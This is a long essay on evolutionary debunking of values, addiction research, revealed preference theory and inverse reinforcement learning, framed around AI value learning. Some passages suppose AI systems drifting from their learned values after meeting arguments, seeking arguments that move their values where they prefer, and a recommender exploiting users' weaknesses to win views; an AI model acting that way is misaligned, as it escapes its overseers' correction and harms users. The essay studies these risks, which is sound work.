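Alternatively, the realist can claim that selection favoured people who recognised what was good. Derek Parfit suggested that humans were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, much as giraffes were for their long necks. Street thinks it is simpler to say that ancestors who felt they should care for their children left more descendants because they did care for them. This explanation works whether or not they were right. It also covers attitudes that many people now reject, such as favouring one's own group over outsiders. A realist who thinks this favouritism is a mistake can hardly explain it as the recognition of a truth.

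The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?* distinguishes Joyce's argument, which concerns the capacity to make moral judgements, from Street's, which concerns the content of people's values. Joyce thinks the capacity evolved because it helped people cooperate, which it could do whether or not there were any moral truths. Usefulness alone wouldn't make a belief suspect. If a forager sees three leopards enter a thicket and two leave, the belief that one remains is useful, but only because it is true. Joyce thinks moral beliefs differ because their usefulness can be explained without assuming that they are true.

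According to Koon's *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (2021), Street and Joyce both conclude that if moral realism is true, people's moral beliefs are systematically unjustified. Street's argument matters more for a machine that learns from choices because it covers desires of every kind, while Joyce's doesn't apply to desires that aren't moral judgements, such as a craving for cigarettes.

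### Arguments against particular values

Other philosophers use evolutionary explanations to challenge some values but still rely on the rest. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that these explanations undercut egoism, the view that people have most reason to pursue their own interests, but not the principle of universal benevolence. Natural selection easily explains why people favour themselves, but it is harder to see how it would have produced equal concern for strangers. If this argument is right, the smoker's health still matters, because universal benevolence includes him, but he loses a reason to think that it matters more than anyone else's.

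In 2017 Isaac Wiegman tried to debunk retributive values. His conclusion would support Russell's decision to give no weight to the creditor's wish for the family to suffer, except to the extent that a penalty would deter. In 2022 François Jaquet argued that people favour their own species because of tribalism, and that the preference is therefore unjustified. Accepting his argument would mean that a machine should give animals' interests more weight than most people's shopping suggests.

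Dale and Saad consider debunking arguments against whole domains of value arguably the least plausible kind, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up so many beliefs. An argument against one value also avoids Street's problem of judging values by other values that are contaminated too, as long as the critic has reason to trust those other values.

### Replies to the evolutionary arguments

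*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. These doubts matter most for Joyce's argument, which depends on humans having an evolved moral capacity. Street thinks an argument like hers would work with any cause that influenced our values extensively enough, so culture could take the place of natural selection if it shaped values without tracking what is good.

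The arguments may also undermine more than they are meant to. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes the common response that if Street's argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Most people find it much harder to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do. Anyone who uses evolution to discredit all values relies on a view of what counts as good evidence for evolution. The objection has little force against Wiegman or Jaquet, who can take ordinary standards of evidence for granted.

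Some realists defend the link between evolution and value. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Others think the link could be indirect. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that if pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, evolution led people towards good things by making them enjoy much of what helped them survive, without giving them any special insight. If that claim about pleasure and pain is false, people's values are badly wrong anyway, and the realist should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had.

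Skarsaune's explanation brings the ratio in the calculation back above 1. People tend to desire what they enjoy, so if enjoyment is usually good, they desire good things more often than bad ones. But the explanation has to assume that pleasure is good, and Street would ask how anyone knows that. She argues that pain is bad partly because the creature feeling it wants it to stop, which makes its badness depend on the creature's attitude.

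Street's solution is to give up realism. On the constructivist view she describes, a person's reasons depend on which of their value judgements would survive scrutiny in light of the others. Evolution then supplies the values people reason from and doesn't distort anything. People can still be mistaken, for example if their contempt for outsiders would not survive that scrutiny. Street counts Railton's account of a person's good as antirealist in this sense, because it makes what is good for someone depend on what they would want with full information.

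On a constructivist view, desires can again be used as evidence, now of what would survive scrutiny. But this helps little with the woman who resents the bakery, since her resentment may well survive scrutiny. Constructivists also can't ignore causes entirely. Dale and Saad imagine someone who thinks wasting food is always wrong, but who would drop this belief after learning certain facts about how it evolved. Evidence for those facts is then evidence against the belief, even for a constructivist.

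### Addiction and the separation of wanting from liking

Skarsaune's explanation depends on people desiring what they enjoy. Addiction can break that connection. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that the brain has partly separate systems for "wanting", the pull of a reward and of anything associated with it, and "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Neither process has to be conscious. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, drives wanting. Robinson and Berridge think that repeated drug use can make the wanting system more sensitive for years, so that the drug attracts the user more and more strongly while giving no more pleasure than before, or less.

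Much of the evidence comes from rats, which lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Berridge, Venier and Robinson (1989) found that rats with almost no dopamine left would starve unless someone fed them, but still licked their lips at sugar as other rats did. Wyvell and Berridge (2000) trained rats to press a lever for sugar and separately taught them that a signal meant sugar was coming. After an injection of amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which raises dopamine there, the signal made the rats press the lever far more, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted the sugar.

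Experimenters can even make an animal want something that hurts it. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) put a rod that gave electric shocks into a rat's cage and used laser light to activate neurons in the rat's amygdala during its encounters with the rod. Rats normally learn to avoid such a rod, but these rats kept returning to touch it. An inverse reinforcement learning system that watched them and had no model of the laser would assign a high reward to being shocked.

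The human evidence is less direct. In a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues, former heroin users could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times. They worked for a low dose of morphine even though the effects they reported were no different from those of a placebo.

Addiction is therefore a debunking case in which researchers know the mechanism and can vary it. They cannot run equivalent experiments on the evolution of human values. When a change in dopamine alters how hard an animal works for a reward but not how much it likes the reward, its effort is poor evidence of its pleasure. Likewise, the smoker's daily packet is weaker evidence that he enjoys smoking than it would be if his habit had not changed his dopamine system.

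This result does not mean that a designer should simply replace wanting with liking. *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* (2022) argues that, for food, liking is less authoritative than wanting. The body takes a long time to register how nutritious a meal was, so taste provides an immediate guess, and wanting follows the later, more accurate assessment. When the two conflict, the essay holds, nutritive value should decide. It cites experiments suggesting that overeating depends more on what the gut detects after a meal than on how good the food tastes. If so, a hungry person's wanting may be better evidence of what their body needs than their enjoyment is, though this long-run value is value for survival, which isn't always what makes a life go well.

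The technical sense of "wanting" also overlaps only partly with ordinary desire. *Wanting and liking*, a literature review for AI safety researchers, treats wanting and liking as components of the brain's reward system. A thirsty person who longs for water is drawn towards it, but the water also seems good to them, which is closer to liking. A finding about dopamine in rats may therefore apply to the smoker's reaching for a packet but not to his considered wish to stop.

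The psychologist Gene Heyman makes a more general objection in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), arguing that most addicts eventually quit, often without treatment, when jobs, money or family give them enough reason to. If he is right, drug use responds to incentives much as other choices do, and drug purchases are better evidence of preferences than Robinson and Berridge's theory suggests. Both accounts could be partly correct, since people can resist a strong craving when they have a strong enough reason.

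### Learning the human reward function

If people can desire things they do not enjoy, a designer could try to learn something more basic than particular desires. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) considers the human reward function, which he describes as a person's innate disposition to treat some stimuli as valuable when learning what else to value. Food, sex and some social interactions count as positive, and injury and illness as negative. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends.

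Butlin asks whether a life with a high reward would be good for the person living it, and checks it against goods that philosophers have listed, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. The life does better than one might expect, since it would include plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It might also include knowledge and skill, because some researchers think people find progress in learning rewarding in itself.

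He also gives reasons for pessimism. In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent, but an animal's brain generates its own reward signal. A machine could therefore give someone a high-reward life by stimulating their brain, and many philosophers would deny that such a life is good. People also seem to learn values through several systems at once. If those systems use different reward functions, there is no single function for a machine to find.

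Appealing to innate rewards is also an odd way to answer Street's argument, because natural selection shaped them more directly than it shaped a taste for books. Butlin addresses this problem by checking the rewards against a list of goods, but this relies on the list to identify which rewards to trust.

### Dale and Saad on what an AI should aim at

Dale and Saad write that evolutionary debunking had not been discussed in the literature on alignment, the task of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They think the subject matters even if the arguments are unsound, because a bad argument could still persuade a system to change its values. An argument that all human values are hopelessly mistaken would leave nothing to align a system with. Telling the system to follow "the true moral theory" would not solve this problem, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement.

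One possible target for value learning is psychological, meaning something about people's minds, most often their preferences. Debunking arguments matter for this target because people may want to give up values that turn out to have disreputable causes, or to follow experts who recommend giving them up. A machine that serves their preferences then has to consider those arguments too.

A procedural target is the output of a procedure, such as a vote or a formula for combining preferences. Debunking arguments can affect both how people vote and who gets to vote. Dale and Saad suggest that a designer might exclude some people's preferences if hostility to outsiders had thoroughly shaped them. Conversely, a debunked bias against digital minds could be a reason to let such minds take part. Debunking arguments may also cast doubt on the procedure itself if people find it fair only because a sense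 of fairness helped their ancestors cooperate.

A normative target specifies values either directly, for example "benefit all sentient beings", or indirectly, as whatever the true moral theory recommends. Debunking can remove some candidate targets, but it can also add others, because people who lose confidence in their own moral views have to take seriously some views they had dismissed.

How much a loss of confidence in a moral theory matters depends on how people should act when unsure about morality. According to a view called My Favourite Theory, they should follow the moral theory they find most credible, so debunking that theory changes what they should do only if another becomes more credible. Other philosophers would weigh each theory by its probability and how much is at stake, so any loss of confidence could change the decision. Dale and Saad point out that both approaches have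 serious problems.

Dale and Saad doubt that standard training methods can handle debunking without help. A system trained by imitation can only learn to respond well from people who respond well, and experts disagree too much to supply an agreed set of good responses. Even if inverse reinforcement learning inferred people's values correctly, the system could still change the values it had learned when it met a debunking argument after deployment. Training it on examples of good reasoning about debunking would require the same agreement among experts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback works best when judging an answer is easier than producing it, as with Christiano's simulated backflip. Few people can judge a debunking argument, and Dale and Saad think it would be reckless to base a high-stakes decision on how an untrained adult responds to one.

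Hiding debunking arguments from the system isn't a promising alternative. Their premises appear throughout the training data, so a capable system could reconstruct the arguments. It might also notice the gap and infer that someone was afraid of what it would conclude. Training it to accept every debunking argument would be worse. If designers train it to accept only some, they need training examples that represent arguments nobody has invented yet. The system might also seek out arguments that would move its values in a direction it already prefers.

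Since a wrong change of values could be catastrophic, while a missed improvement can usually wait, Dale and Saad would rather a system change its values too little than too much. They recommend that it ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. They also suggest a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. To test this, they propose giving three copies of GPT-4 different moral views and showing them fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, and the parliament would pass the test if at least one copy voted against it. A weakness of this design is that copies of one model may make the same mistake for the same reason.

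### Defining human values by their evolution

Roger Dearnaley's *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025) uses evolution for almost the opposite purpose. It proposes that designers define human values as the preferences about outcomes that humans evolved to have. These include a liking for flowers and temperatures of about 75°F, a sense of fairness, and a wish to have all the money in every bank vault in town, along with evolved social compromises that stop people from taking it. Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is still immature, but thinks it gives value learning a clear definition of its target and a theory of when people's values will lead them astray.

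The proposal avoids Street's dilemma by defining "human values" simply as evolved preferences, so natural selection can't have led those values away from some further truth. Dearnaley states that he is describing what people value and makes no claim about what is really good. But Moore's objection to Mill applies here too, since someone can agree that a preference evolved and still ask whether it is worth satisfying.

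A commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* objects that evolved values include tribalism and a taste for dominance. Dearnaley replies that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as one tribe. The commenter answers that technologically advanced tribes are destroying each other now. Dearnaley's reply is good advice, but it concerns what would be adaptive in present conditions, whereas his definition was about what people evolved to want.

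The same difficulty arises with sugar and fat. People evolved to like both when they were scarce, and some now eat enough of them to develop diabetes and heart disease. Dearnaley concedes that evolutionary psychology doesn't really settle whether an AI should let them. He falls back on something like Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. He argues that reflecting on one's instincts is itself an evolved ability, which seems plausible. In the hard cases, though, his proposal still leaves the designer relying on informed preferences.

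The definition may also leave out much of what people care about. In *Could you clarify what you mean by values not being “hack after evolutionary hack”?*, one participant argues that values are closer to products of simple learning processes than to adaptations encoded in the genome. If so, a designer would have to study how each person learned their values, and an evolutionary debunking argument would also omit much of what caused those values.

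*Against Coercion* (2026) also builds on evolution but leaves open whether the human moral sense tracks anything real. It suggests that AI systems could acquire a similar moral sense if they develop under similar pressures, because some values may help any agent flourish. But the human moral sense developed alongside the hostility to outsiders that Street describes, so similar pressures might well produce both.

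### Whether debunking can remove only the harmful desires

Street's list of evolved attitudes includes gratitude, special concern for one's children, and the wish to punish people who do deliberate harm. She explains them all by their contribution to reproduction. If that history discredits the creditor's wish to see the family suffer, it also discredits the parents' love for their children.

Dale and Saad describe how a machine could make this mistake. It might learn to accept Jaquet's argument that tribalism discredits people's preference for their own species. Because loyalty to friends and family also has tribal roots, the machine might then discard the belief that friends and family matter.

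Origins alone can't distinguish the desire to care for children from the desire to humiliate outsiders as evidence of what is good. When a desire is debunked, the probability that its object is good returns to what the other evidence supports. Suppose that evidence gives a probability of 0.95 that caring for children is good, and 0.02 that humiliating outsiders is. Debunking both desires leaves these figures unchanged. The machine would still favour caring for children, but only because of the other evidence, such as how the children and the outsiders fare. Street would add that people assess this evidence with evolved values too.

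A designer could look for finer differences between the causes. A parent's concern grows when a child is ill, so it responds to need, while hostility to outsiders may be triggered by an accent alone. Experiments could measure this difference, but it counts against the hostility only for someone who already thinks that need matters and accents don't.

Debunking is most useful for addiction because a designer has other evidence of what is good for the smoker, such as his considered wish to stop. The woman's resentment is harder. The fact that spite helped her ancestors might be a reason for a machine to stop treating her wish as evidence that the bakery should close. But the machine would have a similar reason to disregard her affection for her own children. To treat the two differently, it would have to consider what the closure would do to the family.

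## What mathematics shows about inferring preferences from choices

A machine could disregard the smoker's purchases if it knew that a craving caused them. But a sales record lists only what he bought, so the machine would have to infer the craving too. Economists and computer scientists have proved several results about how much one can infer from choices. One of the most discouraging applies even to a machine that knows what a person would do in every situation.

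### When choices fit a ranking

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of utility, which most economists thought was unmeasurable, and to work only with observable choices. Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* how the project instead led back to preferences and utility. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that suitable restrictions on choices have the same consequences for consumer demand as the older theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use these tools to predict what people will choose from new menus.

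The best-known restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Osmani's *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* states roughly that if I choose $x$ when $y$ is available, then I can't choose $y$ another time when $x$ is available. Suppose that on Monday a kiosk sells cigarettes and nicotine gum at the same price, and a smoker buys cigarettes. On Tuesday the kiosk also has mints. If he buys gum on Tuesday, he violates the axiom, because cigarettes were still available. If he buys cigarettes on both days, a ranking with cigarettes at the top fits both choices and predicts what he will buy at the next kiosk.

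The weak axiom alone doesn't guarantee that a person's choices fit a ranking. Someone who chooses cigarettes over gum, gum over mints, and mints over cigarettes never reverses a choice between the same two things, yet no ranking fits all three choices. Houthakker's stronger condition rules out such loops.

When choices pass these tests, the resulting ranking summarizes them compactly and often predicts later choices well. But people who want different things can make identical, perfectly consistent purchases, as willing and unwilling addicts can. Consistency means only that some ranking fits the choices, which doesn't give anyone a reason to satisfy that ranking.

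### Sen's objections and Thoma's defence

Amartya Sen made this complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977), quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Economists, he argued, give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. A person with no use for distinctions between these four things may choose consistently, Sen wrote, but "must be a bit of a fool."

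Sen also distinguished sympathy from commitment. If I feel better when you do, I have sympathy for you, and helping you may still be good for me. Commitment can lead me to act against my own welfare because I think I ought to. If a shopper boycotts a cheap brand on principle and buys an expensive one she dislikes, her revealed preferences will rank the expensive one higher. A machine that treated this ranking as a measure of her welfare would conclude that she enjoys the expensive brand more. Osmani adds that, for Sen, a rational person also examines their own preferences and may rank the preferences they could have. The smoker would rank not wanting cigarettes above wanting them, but can't choose between those preferences at the kiosk.

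Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. His example is a guest who leaves the last apple on the table because taking it would look greedy, but who takes one when there are several. The guest's choice between an apple and no apple reverses, which violates the weak axiom, even though it is not irrational to be polite.

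An economist can reply that taking the last apple and taking one of several are different options, so the guest never reversed a choice. That seems right, but it relies on knowing that the guest cares about looking greedy. If any difference made two options different, cigarettes on Monday and cigarettes on Tuesday would be different options, and no choices could be inconsistent.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma accepts part of this criticism but still defends revealed preference theory. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma 2020) argues that economists need only a "limited mentalism" about how they describe the options. In her example, which Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who doesn't know about the mistake will expect Sam to enjoy wasabi by the spoonful in future. Thoma thinks that if economists describe the options as Sam sees them,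 they can still treat a preference as just a pattern in Sam's choices.

Economists have a good reason to leave the psychological causes of choice unspecified. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and psychologists disagree about much of how this works. As Thoma (2021) points out in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, a theory that leaves these causes open can cover all of them, and economists have even applied it fruitfully to rats and pigeons. Thoma also doubts that the preferences in economic models correspond to anything in most people's heads. For example, someone might usually drink coffee but have tea before an important meeting. To fit these choices into one ranking, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one. The person choosing probably has no attitude to options specified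 so finely, and simply likes the taste of coffee and sometimes wants to keep calm.

Beck replies that economists can treat the mind as a black box and still regard preferences as mental states. They could define a preference by its causes and effects, whatever goes on inside the person, and then use it to explain a choice. If a preference for the vegetarian dish is only a pattern of choosing it, citing the preference as the cause of the choice explains nothing. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that the modern theory escapes part of Sen's critique, but the critique still applies outside consumer choice and markets, where people may be unable to rank some of their options.

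Thoma's defence works for someone forecasting cigarette sales, but it helps a designer of value learning much less. On her definition, "he prefers cigarettes" describes what a smoker buys, so it can't also be an independent reason to supply him. She holds that explanations of behaviour refer to coarser attitudes, such as liking coffee, which someone has to infer from the pattern of choices. A value learner has to infer these attitudes too.

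### Rewards that make any behaviour optimal

Inverse reinforcement learning, the search for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour, has had a version of this problem from the start. Ng and Russell noted in 2000 that a reward function that assigns zero to everything explains any behaviour. If nothing matters to a smoker, buying cigarettes and not buying them are equally optimal. One early remedy for such "degenerate" solutions was to choose the reward function under which the person's actual behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the programmer, not the behaviour.

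Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or raising each by the same constant doesn't change the best course of action. According to Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching someone behave optimally in a wide enough range of environments resolves other ambiguities. For example, an observer learns more about how much a smoker wants cigarettes if the smoker walks a mile to buy them than if the smoker lives above the shop.

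Imperfect choices can reveal more about preferences than perfect ones. If a man always chooses optimally and always buys cigarettes, we can infer only that he values buying at least as much as not buying. If he instead follows the Boltzmann rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always, how often he buys indicates how much more he values buying. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that when people follow this rule and the machine has the right settings for it, a reward function that fits their behaviour will rank every possible course of action as their true one does. This guarantee would largely solve the problem of inferring preferences from choices if people followed the rule.

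### Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

People don't follow it, because many of their mistakes run in one direction. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a machine could learn a person's mistakes and reward function together. They use *policy* for what a person would do in each situation, and *planner* for whatever turns the person's reward function into a policy, including all biases and lapses. If $R$ is the reward function, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the policy, then

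$$p(R) = \pi$$

They assume that the machine already knows $\pi$ perfectly, so that watching the person any longer would teach it nothing. Its task is to split $\pi$ into $p$ and $R$, and there is always more than one way to do it. For a smoker who buys a packet every day, three of the possible splits are these:

| Planner | Reward function | What a machine would do to maximise that reward |
|---|---|---|
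| Rational: picks the action with the highest reward | $R$: 1 for buying, 0 for not buying | Keep him supplied with cigarettes |
| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest reward | $-R$: −1 for buying, 0 for not buying | Keep cigarettes away from him |
| Fixed habit: buys a packet whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything | Anything, since all outcomes score the same |

All three predict the same purchases. The habit planner ignores rewards, so it predicts these purchases under any reward function. The smoker could care only about stamps, never act on that preference, and still make the same purchases out of habit. Without an assumption about his planner, even complete knowledge of his behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

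Acting cautiously can't guarantee a machine low regret, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the gap between the best score the machine could have achieved and the score it did achieve. Whatever the machine does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

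Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that we can't rule out these silly-looking explanations by preferring simpler ones, as scientists normally would. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A planner and a reward function together generate the person's behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But each pair in the table is little more than a description of the behaviour with a line or two of extra code, so these pairs are among the simplest explanations available.

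The anti-rational explanation also produces the same behaviour as the true planner and reward function, with a program that is hardly any longer. It puts one minus sign in front of the true reward function and another inside the planner, so that the planner reverses the reward before using it. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who wants something and usually gets it from a person who wants the opposite and usually fails.

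One step in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a machine looking for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They argue that the true explanation would have to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and they note that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating desires from errors. The conjecture is plausible but unproven, and the argument about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

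An explanation's complexity also depends on the programming language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is one character long, but they would have to know the correct explanation first.

Armstrong gives a simpler illustration in a post on the forum LessWrong. A machine keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, after which it presses a different button. The machine may want to press the first button, and the switch overrides its wishes, which Armstrong compares to forced brain surgery. It may have wanted to press the second button all along, and the switch frees it to do so, which he compares to release from annoying social obligations. Or the switch may change what the machine wants, which he compares to a change in what gives someone pleasure. The machine's entire program is already known, so no further facts about it could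 decide between these interpretations.

A commenter on the post objected that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. He had once picked up a kitchen knife and made a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. An anti-rational explanation of that choice implies that he wanted to be stabbed, and he argued that a machine could reject this as absurd, along with many similar explanations. Armstrong agreed that such examples rule out a great many reward functions but doubted that they would leave only safe ones. He said he wasn't rejecting inverse reinforcement learning and hoped to find the assumptions that would make it work.

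The commenter is right that nobody needs to take the anti-rational theory of human beings seriously, but his test works because everyone already agrees that being stabbed is bad for him. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share many of them, since people constantly judge what others want and often agree. People agree much less about cigarettes. And a machine built on the assumption that nobody wants to be hurt would infer the wrong preferences for a man who thinks he deserves to suffer.

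### The smoker in numbers

Most real disagreements are between two sensible explanations, and a small calculation shows that these can be just as hard to separate. For a choice between two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the logistic rule, which Christiano and colleagues also used for their pairs of clips. If buying a packet is worth $v$ more to the smoker than not buying one, and the setting for reliability, $\beta$, is 1, then

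$$P(\text{buy}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v}}$$

Suppose he buys cigarettes on 73% of his visits to the shop. The formula gives $v = +1$, so a machine that assumes his choices reflect his values will infer that smoking is, on balance, good for him by his own standards.

Suppose instead that smoking gives him 4 units of pleasure at once and 6 units of harm later, and that he gives the future only half its proper weight when he decides. In the shop, buying is worth $4 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 = +1$ to him, so he again buys 73% of the time. But at full weight it is worth $4 - 6 = -2$. A pleasure of 2 and a harm of 2 would fit equally well, with a full value of 0, and so would a pleasure of 10 and a harm of 18, with a full value of −8. We can't tell from his purchases which figures are right, because all of them predict the same 73%.

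It can help to ask him a week ahead, much as experiments on self-control do, whether he wants a packet on a given day. The pleasure and the harm are then both in the future, so if he gives the future half weight, saying yes is worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \times (4 - 6) = -1$, and he will say yes 27% of the time. If smoking is really worth +1 to him and he gives the future full weight, he will still say yes 73% of the time.

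| | Buys in the shop | Says yes a week ahead | Value at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking is worth +1 and he weighs the future fully | 73% | 73% | +1 |
| Pleasure 4, later harm 6, and he gives the future half weight | 73% | 27% | −2 |

A short series of questions would show which row describes him. If his choices are equally noisy on both occasions and only these two explanations are possible, three yeses out of ten would shift the odds by a factor of about 55 ($e^4$) towards the explanation that he neglects the future. But the sign-reversed version of that explanation would fit his answers equally well. In that version, a cigarette causes him 4 units of discomfort now and brings 6 units of benefit later, and he reliably picks the worse option at both times.

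The advance choices show that he decides differently when the choice is further off. As with the choice between £10 now and £25 later, they don't show which decision should count. His sincere wish to stop is a reason to side with his plan not to smoke. But a woman who resolves every Monday to work late on Friday, and goes to dinner with her friends every Friday instead, shows the same pattern, and plenty of people would say her Friday choice is better. A machine that always trusted advance plans would favour her working late.

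### Adding assumptions about how people choose

These results leave room for a machine that starts with good assumptions, and researchers have tried several kinds.

The most direct approach is to include people's likely mistakes in the model of how they choose. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, begin with someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and remark that a model may predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value. They model people who may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, which gives temptations disproportionate weight when they are near. They then infer which combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases best explain a person's actions.

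The program was tested on people walking round a small grid of streets in search of a meal. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to a branch nearer her starting point. The program infers either that her choices are very noisy, or that she somewhat prefers the café but didn't foresee that she would give in to the doughnuts. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she did foresee giving in. These inferences depend on the routes, which a record of purchases would leave out.

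In another test, the program's data showed one person eating at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once. It calculated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café, then asked them to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's. The subjects gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

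This result is encouraging because the program recovered a preference that counting meals would have got backwards. It could do this because the programmers had told it that temptation exists and what form it takes. Its agreement with human judges is good evidence that it reasons as people do, but doesn't show that people are right about Alice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any list of biases depends on what psychologists know at the time, and that a machine will misinterpret choices caused by a bias missing from the list. Shah and colleagues propose learning the biases from data, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem then returns unless the programmer restricts which kinds of error people are assumed to make.

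Knowing people's weaknesses also makes a machine better at exploiting them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 videos for a user each day. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys and five to tricks such as cliffhangers. If $\Delta_R^2$ measures how badly a video fits the user's preferences and $\Delta_p^2$ how badly it fits the user's weaknesses, the user watches to the end with probability

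$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

and gains $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ from doing so, compared with spending the time on something else. A video with a preference mismatch of 0.05 and a weakness mismatch of 0.7 would hold the user 47% of the time and be worth +5. One with mismatches of 0.13 and 0.12 would hold the user 78% of the time and be worth −3, and a system that wants its videos watched to the end will choose it.

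Averaged over 150 simulated users, a system that knew users' preferences and weaknesses and tried to get its videos watched succeeded about 77% of the time and left users worse off by about 2.4 units. A system that picked the best video for each user got its videos watched about 46% of the time, and its users gained about 3 units. Among the systems that tried to get views, the one that initially knew only preferences did the least harm, although it did more as it learned users' weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a machine should learn values directly if it can, rather than learning people's biases first. The figures follow from their assumptions, such as that tricks are worth nothing to the user, but the simulation shows why a correct model of biases is not enough to make a machine safe.

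Another approach is to look for more informative choices. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) takes as its main example a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If every diagnosis were certain, all doctors would treat the sick and send the healthy home, and an observer would learn nothing about their priorities. When the diagnosis is uncertain, a doctor must weigh one mistake against the other. Let $c$ be the loss from treating a healthy patient and $1 - c$ the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. A doctor who starts treating at 25% therefore regards a missed heart attack as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

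Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can measure this threshold as precisely as they like if enough cases fall near it. Halving the margin of error takes about twice as many decisions. Under certain conditions the method works even for a doctor who ignores some of the test results, which makes it an exception to the rule that flawed choices obscure preferences.

Inferring preferences this way depends on two assumptions that fit doctors better than smokers. The first is that each case has a correct answer and the decision maker always prefers it to the incorrect one, which excludes anti-rational planners from the start. The second is that the doctor and the observer both know the true probabilities. If a doctor mistakes a 25% risk for a 50% risk, and treats only when she thinks the risk is at least 50%, an observer who knows the true risk will conclude that she considers a missed heart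 attack three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she actually considers them equally bad.

Most things people care about never come up in their choices. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. He proposes that machines infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. A simple reward function might record only that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. A model that represents her reasons can infer that she values being free of flu, and then predict her attitude to anything else that affects her chances of catching it.

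His formula defines a thing's value to a person as its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. If flu is worth −10 to Miriam and she believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth $0.3 \times 10 = 3$ to her. The formula is a sensible way to extend what a machine has learned, and it explains why people can predict that a stranger would object to a scorpion. It assumes that the stranger's values fit together rationally, with means serving ends.

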